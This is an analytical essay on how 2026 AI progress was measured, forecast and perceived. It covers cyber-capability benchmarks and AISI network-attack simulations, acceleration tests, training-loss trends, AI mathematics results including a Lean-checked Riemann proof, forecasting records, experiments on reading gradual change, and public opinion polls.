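In June, Epoch AI tried to measure the jump by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, much as it does for the ECI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the best models had followed a straight line on this index since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

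Seven months is far smaller than the jumps of a century or more that AI Impacts found in ships and telegraph cables, and well short of the four-year jump in chess ratings in 2008. It still matters because the field moves so quickly. If the index and AISI's horizon move together, seven months of progress at the faster rate means tasks 2.8 times as long.

Some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that they had a point, because the first published tests often used a version of Mythos Preview from partway through development. Anthropic's partners received a stronger version on 7 April. AISI tested both versions in two simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. The first simulation has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours.

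| Model | Average steps completed in the first simulation | Full successes in the first | Full successes in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | none | none |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In the first simulation, GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos Preview each had three full successes. The April version had six, but each model made only ten attempts. If the April version and GPT-5.5 were equally good at this simulation, the April version would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time by chance. It also succeeded three times in the second simulation, where every other model failed, so luck is less likely to explain the whole difference.

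The simulations are also easier than real targets because they have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion. Early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 relied on tests where both models were already close to the maximum score, which can be well below 100%. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, estimates that only 60–70% of its tasks are possible. Epoch AI therefore counts 65% as full marks, and found that its results hardly depend on the exact figure. On newer tests that left room for higher scores, the gap between the two models was clear.

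Much of the estimated seven-month lead comes from four benchmarks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulations and SCONE-Bench. Anthropic created SCONE-Bench and supported the development of ExploitGym and ExploitBench. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and ExploitGym and ExploitBench are academic projects, but AISI's simulations are the only one of the four without Anthropic's involvement. The simulations also show the model ahead of the trend. Together with AISI's other tests, they make it likely that the lead was real, though its size is much less certain than the seven-month figure suggests.

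### More flaws found, and more money spent looking

Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw that somebody has already described. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and it impressed people most in April. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for it, so it counted the serious vulnerabilities in public records from 21 organisations that had used Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

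Those records trail the discoveries because software companies usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that users have time to update. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls public disclosures a lagging indicator for this reason. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, and most of these weren't yet public.

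Project Glasswing also led people to look harder for flaws, so the increase alone doesn't prove a leap in ability. Companies that had never run a large AI search of their own code suddenly had a powerful model, free credits and a good reason to hurry. OpenAI started a similar programme, Daybreak. If an organisation triples its spending on searches and each dollar finds as many flaws as before, it will find three times as many flaws with the same model. Epoch AI couldn't separate this effect from the effect of a better model.

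Mozilla's work on Firefox comes closest to a fair comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The earlier search should have removed some of the easier flaws, which makes the second result more impressive. But Anthropic, which reports the comparison, doesn't say how much computing or staff time went into either search.

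Mythos Preview found far less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reported one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Several AI scanners had already searched curl, which is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Epoch AI takes the modest result as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but a program with few flaws left is a poor test of a better model, because even a perfect model would find almost nothing. The security company AISLE reports that some small open models could also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

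Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting software flaws, and that it was probably better at finding them because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Anthropic's figures for open-source software support the claim about false alarms more than the claim about judgment. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated as serious. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

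Fewer false alarms save a lot of human work, which was in short supply. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them by 22 May. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The capability had arrived within weeks, but the organisations that needed to respond could work only as fast as their volunteers.

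Access then widened in stages. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. A modestly stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, followed a week later. By October, qualifying security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

### An acceleration that was already two years old

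People who are surprised by a model often conclude that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on 16 April during the IMF meetings, tested for acceleration on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

A curve that bends upwards can nearly always fit past data more closely than a straight line, so the researchers judged each curve by its forecasts. They fitted it to the data up to a certain date, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The eight curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

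A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its exact rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. One possible reason is that it gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. Another is that its data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

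Epoch AI dates this acceleration to 2024. The ECI's growth rate rose by 90% that April, and the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% that October. Officials who said in April 2026 that AI was moving faster than they had realised were right, but the acceleration had begun about two years earlier. The evidence is also limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Finding and exploiting software flaws is one of these fields, because a program can test whether an exploit works.

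It is harder to say whether progress sped up again around the time of Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests, the model scored 5.8 points above the company's previous trend of about 13.6 points a year. That is a lead of about five months, similar to Epoch AI's result for cyber skills. But Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only one point above the previous trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's public ECI gave different impressions that spring because Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's.

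*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, explains the apparent second acceleration by separating the ECI scores by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the leading edge isn't moving at four times its original rate. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year or more after OpenAI did. The data for each company are sparse, but the explanation gives some reason to doubt that AI had begun to accelerate its own development, since a similar speedup happened in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it.

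### The bend in OpenAI's training data

The most dramatic evidence of acceleration in 2026 came in November, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures even though this helped competitors, because he wants AI companies to use training loss in shared safety standards.

Training loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training turn it into an assistant. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability p that it assigned to the fourth. Do the same for every token in a long text, and the loss is

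L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N.

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If the loss falls by d, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct token rises by a factor of e^d.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's measurements of the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which had been kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and then began to rise by 17% a year. At these rates, the loss falls more in nine months after the break than in four years before it.

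On this measure, OpenAI's trend did jump, but the slow progress before the jump is just as odd. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time, reasoning models appeared and the ECI sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this first stage of training for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model behind the first big drop, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep line is largely delayed progress, and it should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

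The way the loss was measured may also explain part of the curve's shape. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the average loss per token, and its figures may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The token change happened about two years before the bend, so it could distort the slow part of the curve but is unlikely to explain the sudden drop in 2026.

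Even a real bend in the loss curve doesn't necessarily mean an equal bend in what models can do. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that their capability scores were 22 points apart. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss leaves this stage out entirely.

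Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress the loss misses. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at the same loss still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best such models (95% interval 35–75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, capability would keep rising at about half its usual speed even if the loss stayed constant, and a sevenfold change in the loss would produce a much smaller change in the overall trend. This helps explain how the trend in OpenAI's loss could change so sharply in 2026 while the ECI and METR's own index showed no matching break.

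The loss also doesn't show which abilities a model will gain. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who responded to the chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". An official with access to OpenAI's figures in early 2026 could have seen that the models were getting better at predicting code, but somebody still had to build a simulated company network and test the models on it to learn that they could now break in.

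## Mathematics from 2021 to 2026, where specialists were surprised

AI's progress in mathematics surprised professional forecasters and AI researchers in 2022, and many mathematicians in 2026. They were surprised even though mathematics ought to be one of the easier fields in which to predict AI progress, since answers are right or wrong and researchers have published test scores for years.

### The forecasting contest of 2021

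In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. One was MMLU, the test on which GPT-3 had scored 44%. Another was MATH, a set of problems from American high-school competitions that Steinhardt's group had released that January. Computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, compared their first predictions with the results:

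| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Image recognition under deliberate attack, however, improved less than they expected. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

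Google published the 50.3% result, from its model Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the forecasts. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecasts would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

In this case the trend was misleading. The paper that introduced MATH reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that larger models alone wouldn't be enough. But hardly anyone had tried to do well on the test. One reader of Steinhardt's post recalled that the only results available in mid-2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, tested without step-by-step reasoning. Google later trained Minerva on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The old scores mostly reflected how little effort people had made, as with Go before DeepMind took it up.

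Machine-learning researchers probably did worse than the forecasters. Steinhardt had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believes most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. At least one person told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But none of these researchers had recorded a prediction, so this comparison relies partly on memory.

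The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence. Machine-learning experts' 2016 forecasts were reasonably accurate overall, though language abilities arrived sooner than they expected and robotics and games later. In mid-2022, experts thought it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer factual questions better than an expert with a search engine. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both milestones within months. The base model behind ChatGPT already existed at the time of the survey, so some of the abilities the experts were predicting were close to being in use.

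### Better forecasts of scores than of events

Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022 and did much better. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his prediction, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) ranks himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, followed by the AI experts in a 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters (generalists with excellent records), and last the Hypermind forecasters. The superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the other participants.

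The experts may have improved partly because Steinhardt was now judging written probabilities, with small rewards for accuracy, instead of casual remarks. Some had also seen Minerva's result before they answered.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a more recent survey, in which 421 people predicted AI scores for the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. That was impressive, but the jump that was hardest to predict had already happened. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, when the previous record was 2%, and the survey's organisers updated their figures while people were still answering. Most respondents also followed AI closely, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

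The same people had predicted the progress in mathematics almost exactly, but they were much worse at predicting what would happen outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many people would worry about AI, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

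Forecasts for 2026 have often been too cautious about mathematics. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored predictions she had made in January. She had put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad at about 80%, and several systems solved it in July. She had put the chance of AI writing a paper from scratch that a top journal would accept at only about 20%. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she judged that this milestone had been reached "in spirit", though people doubted that the agents could write the papers by themselves. She had thought it equally unlikely that AI could organise a wedding for 100 guests, and that was still far off.

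Other predictions were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during 2025. Each of these seven famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. No model solved one that year, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026.

### From school competitions to open problems

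The scores on tests with known answers rose as follows. The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the result for 2025:

| Date | Test | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | MATH | 7% |
| June 2022 | MATH | 50% |
| June 2023 | MATH | 70% |
| December 2024 | FrontierMath | 24% |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score |
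| End of 2025 | FrontierMath | 41% |
| July 2026 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 42 of 42 points |

AI's early contributions to research mathematics were small. By late May 2025, mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). An expert might have needed a few months for any one of these results, while the team got comparable ones in a day or two.

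In February 2026, Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, still thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he hadn't seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) didn't disagree and compared AI to an early-career graduate student, but warned that this could change quickly. Its author would have said a few months earlier that AI had yet to prove a new theorem.

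On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, followed in September.

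On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians came to call the release "The Drop". The day before the release, *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) stated that language models "gained the ability to do mathematical research" in 2026 and could produce a decent result within an hour.

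### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every s at which the function is zero should have a real part of exactly ½. The positions of these zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

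A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, requires only that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved it and that human experts had already worked through the argument.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, published the full proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. He used Lean because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic, but no one yet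 understood the proof.

This proof took far more guidance than the October results, most of which came from a single prompt. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) puts the work at about six weeks, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites coverage that describes months of repeated attempts under an expert's direction. Alpöge also said the timing of the announcement was subject to a constraint he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, so the company may have known about the proof before the public date.

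### What young mathematicians had already noticed

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents replied before OpenAI's October release, and all of them replied before the Riemann proof.

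DeepTech also reports that more than three quarters of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI. More than half of those who used it for research didn't enjoy doing so, yet about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. One respondent wrote that they planned to ignore the threat for now but be ready to change careers.

Brandenberger and colleagues stress that the survey is informal. It spread through mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. The 69.9% figure also reflects only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who had decided to leave.

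Even so, these mathematicians noticed before most of the public, though about a year after the first gold-medal score at the olympiad. Their own use of AI grew over the same months. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints that mentioned using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. About one in 17 of the August preprints said that AI had done a major part of the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians disclosing their use of AI more often. Congress had been considering bills on frontier models since July, before the largest results, so any effect of mathematics on policy is hard to isolate.

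### Had the trend predicted it?

A model that can do nine tenths of what a proof requires still leaves the problem open, so its progress on a single famous problem doesn't show until it can solve the whole problem. Across many problems, a steady rise in ability can produce a rapidly growing number of solutions. As an invented example, suppose 4,000 open problems have difficulties that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and AI solves every problem below its own ability. At an ability of 70 it solves about five of them, at 80 about 90, and at 90 more than 630. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. If real difficulties are spread in this way, the model was still at a stage where each equal gain in ability brings more new solutions than the last.

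Forecasters could extend a line of FrontierMath scores, but nobody knew how hard the Riemann hypothesis was on that scale. More than 160 years of failed human attempts are a poor measure of how hard it is for a system that can produce 17 million lines of checked argument. Benchmarks also limit a model's attempts, whereas a company can spend months on one problem. The proof of the weaker hypothesis was a useful warning, but it became public only a month before the proof of the full one.

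Expectations for the Millennium problems varied widely:

- In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave 38% to *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question that the user isinlor had posted on Metaculus in 2020.
- A panel of experts gave 20% to AI solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.
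- In June 2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and the question required an AI working independently and publication in a journal.
- After the Navier–Stokes result, superforecasters gave 10% to another Millennium problem falling by the end of 2026, as Williams reports.
- Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, speculated in the autumn of 2026 that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

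A single case doesn't badly discredit the 10% forecast, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Tao's guess was further off.

Faster progress explains some of the surprise. Scores on Epoch AI's index of mathematics benchmarks had already started rising faster when reasoning models arrived. By early March 2026, Cotra's forecast for the time horizon on software tasks also looked too low. A threshold can't explain that error, because the horizon rises continuously. Across all her categories, she estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected in January. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while tasks such as organising a party were roughly on schedule. This fits the pattern of faster gains where a computer can check the work.

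But a speedup of that size moves a distant date by much less than the forecasters' error. If Tao's only mistake had been to expect progress at two thirds of its true speed, the proof would have taken 16 years instead of 24 and come in 2042 rather than 2050. Most of the remaining error came from misjudging how much progress the proof required. It may even have been closer to human reach than people thought. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, though within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

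## Experiments on how people read gradual change

The forecasters who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics had years of scores to look at. Most people see far less of the evidence, and experiments show that they misread gradual change in fairly regular ways even when given all the numbers. The clearest of these experiments are about epidemics and the climate. The few on AI mostly test how people react to a warning rather than how they read a trend.

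### Guessing the size of an epidemic

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to judge exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested for this bias in 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them studying science or engineering. The experiment ran on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Switzerland had closed its schools and non-essential shops because of Covid-19. Participants read about an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease and guessed, without a calculator, how many it would have after 30 days. The growth was given as a daily rate to one group of 116 and as the equivalent doubling time to another group of 111.

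| Growth | True number of cases | Median guess from the daily rate | Median guess from the doubling time | Share who guessed too low (rate / doubling time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% / 41% |
| 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% / 67% |

Doubling times probably help because people can count doublings in their heads. A quantity that doubles every three days doubles ten times in 30 days, which takes 1,000 to about a million. The median guess of 256,000 is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times, so the typical student may have stopped two doublings too early.

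Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, describe a model by Levy and Tasoff that treats people's beliefs as a mixture of exponential and linear growth:

b(t) = ακ(1 + ρ)ᵗ + (1 − α)κ(1 + ρt),

where κ is the starting number, ρ the growth rate and t the time. Somebody with α = 1 is exactly right, and somebody with α = 0 expects the same number of new cases every day. For the group that read daily rates, the median guess gives an α of about 0.15 at 9% growth but less than 0.01 at 26%. So the faster the disease spread, the closer the typical guess came to a straight line, and no single value of α describes both answers.

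The other two groups guessed how long the country would take to reach a million cases at the faster rate. Their median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Miscounting the doublings affects an estimate of time much less than an estimate of cases. A person who stops two doublings early gets the number of cases wrong by a factor of four, but the time wrong by only six days.

Knowing about the bias didn't remove it. Afterwards, 83% of the students who had read daily rates and 91% of those who had read doubling times said that most other participants had guessed too low. So at least 73% of the first group and 58% of the second must have both made the mistake and expected it in others. Schonger and Sele also cite earlier attempts to teach people about exponential growth. Some reduced the bias, and others had almost no effect.

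### A lake that freezes or doesn't

People can also see a jump where there is none. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told Americans about an imaginary town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each winter over the same period. Both graphs reflected the same gradual warming.

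SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* reports that people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, while those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. With data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26–0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66% of the temperature group.

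In a further experiment with almost 400 people, 73% of those who saw the lake data reported a turning point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The underlying warming had no turning point. Liu and colleagues used a computational model to explain the result, and they suggest that yes-or-no data create an "illusion" of a sudden shift.

A hypothetical lake shows how this could work. Its average winter temperature starts two degrees below the level at which the lake freezes and rises by one degree every 20 years, and single winters vary around the average with a standard deviation of one degree. The chance of ice is 98% at the start, 84% after 20 years, 50% after 40, 16% after 60 and 2% after 80. Nearly all the early winters are "frozen" and nearly all the late ones are "not frozen", so a viewer can sum up the record as two periods with a break in the middle. The temperature graph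 is harder to sum up that way because the line keeps rising within each period.

I think only part of this is an illusion. The lake did go from reliable to useless for skating within a few decades, much as the machine that writes ten-digit numbers goes from a waste of time to well worth using. The mistake is to infer that the climate itself changed suddenly. More than half of the people who saw the temperature graph also found a turning point, so the lake data strengthened an existing tendency to see one.

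Crossing a threshold seems to matter in other settings too. In the experiments in *Perceiving attitude change*, 2,880 participants in total, a person's shift from a negative to a positive opinion looked bigger than an equal shift from negative to less negative. *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress* reports 14 experiments with 10,556 adults, in which participants tended to dismiss a wrongdoer's improvement as "all the same" if it fell short of full reform. They took falling short as a sign that the wrongdoer wasn't serious about changing. That reasoning hardly applies to a benchmark score, so the result is a weaker guide to AI than the size of the study suggests.

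In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) asked people to judge from a series of signals whether the process behind them had changed. Participants gave too much weight to the signals and too little to the properties of the system that produced them, such as how noisy it was. Twenty rounds of practice helped on average, but in some of the 12 versions of the task people learned virtually nothing. Commentators who saw a plateau in GPT-5 made a similar mistake, since its lead over the previous record was smaller than the uncertainty in a single score.

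### Telling people when AI will arrive

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the question of AI timing. In March 2024, the study divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast.

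Nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and they didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, they found that reading any forecast increased worry but didn't change policy views. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that 2060 was the only date that significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. That doesn't establish that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did, because one result can be statistically significant while a similar one falls just short.

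The null result is evidence against a large effect. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment would usually have detected a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, less than half the size of the lake effect, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also tested only one short text, and participants had little reason to trust a single paragraph about 2026 over what they already believed.

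Some participants may already have believed the most alarming version of the text. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports an American survey in which the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years. The definitions differ, but if many participants in March 2024 expected something like this by 2026, that version gave them no new information.

### Arguments and demonstrations

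In a larger experiment later in 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to test political arguments about automation and AI (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician, or no statement.

Among participants given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement's effect ranged from 10.8 points in Italy to a statistically insignificant 2.7 in Germany. The effects were roughly twice as large among participants who made fewer than three mistakes on questions about the text, though these careful readers may differ from other people in other ways.

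Wanting intervention didn't lead people to do more about it. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on their willingness to sign a petition, and the other two statements reduced it by about three points. Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one, but only around 3% did.

About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining difference between the groups. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the full original effect but could have missed one half as large. Donald Trump was elected and the German government fell between the two surveys, and either event could have outweighed the effect of one short text.

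Demonstrations may influence people more than dates or speeches do. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This is one unpublished study, but it fits the history of ChatGPT, which people noticed once they could watch it do something they might want done.

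Video demonstrations can also mislead people. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) reports a survey experiment in six countries on videos that used computer-generated images or a hidden human operator. Viewers who weren't told this formed a distorted idea of what robots can do. A vivid demonstration changes minds whether or not the robot has the ability shown, so it is a poor substitute for measuring that ability.

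### The polls of 2026

If dates and arguments barely move people, one might expect the public to be calm about the pace of AI. It isn't. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls:

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 voters | use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
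| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | companies should slow down or stop until safety can be evaluated | 77% | – | – |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 voters | advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

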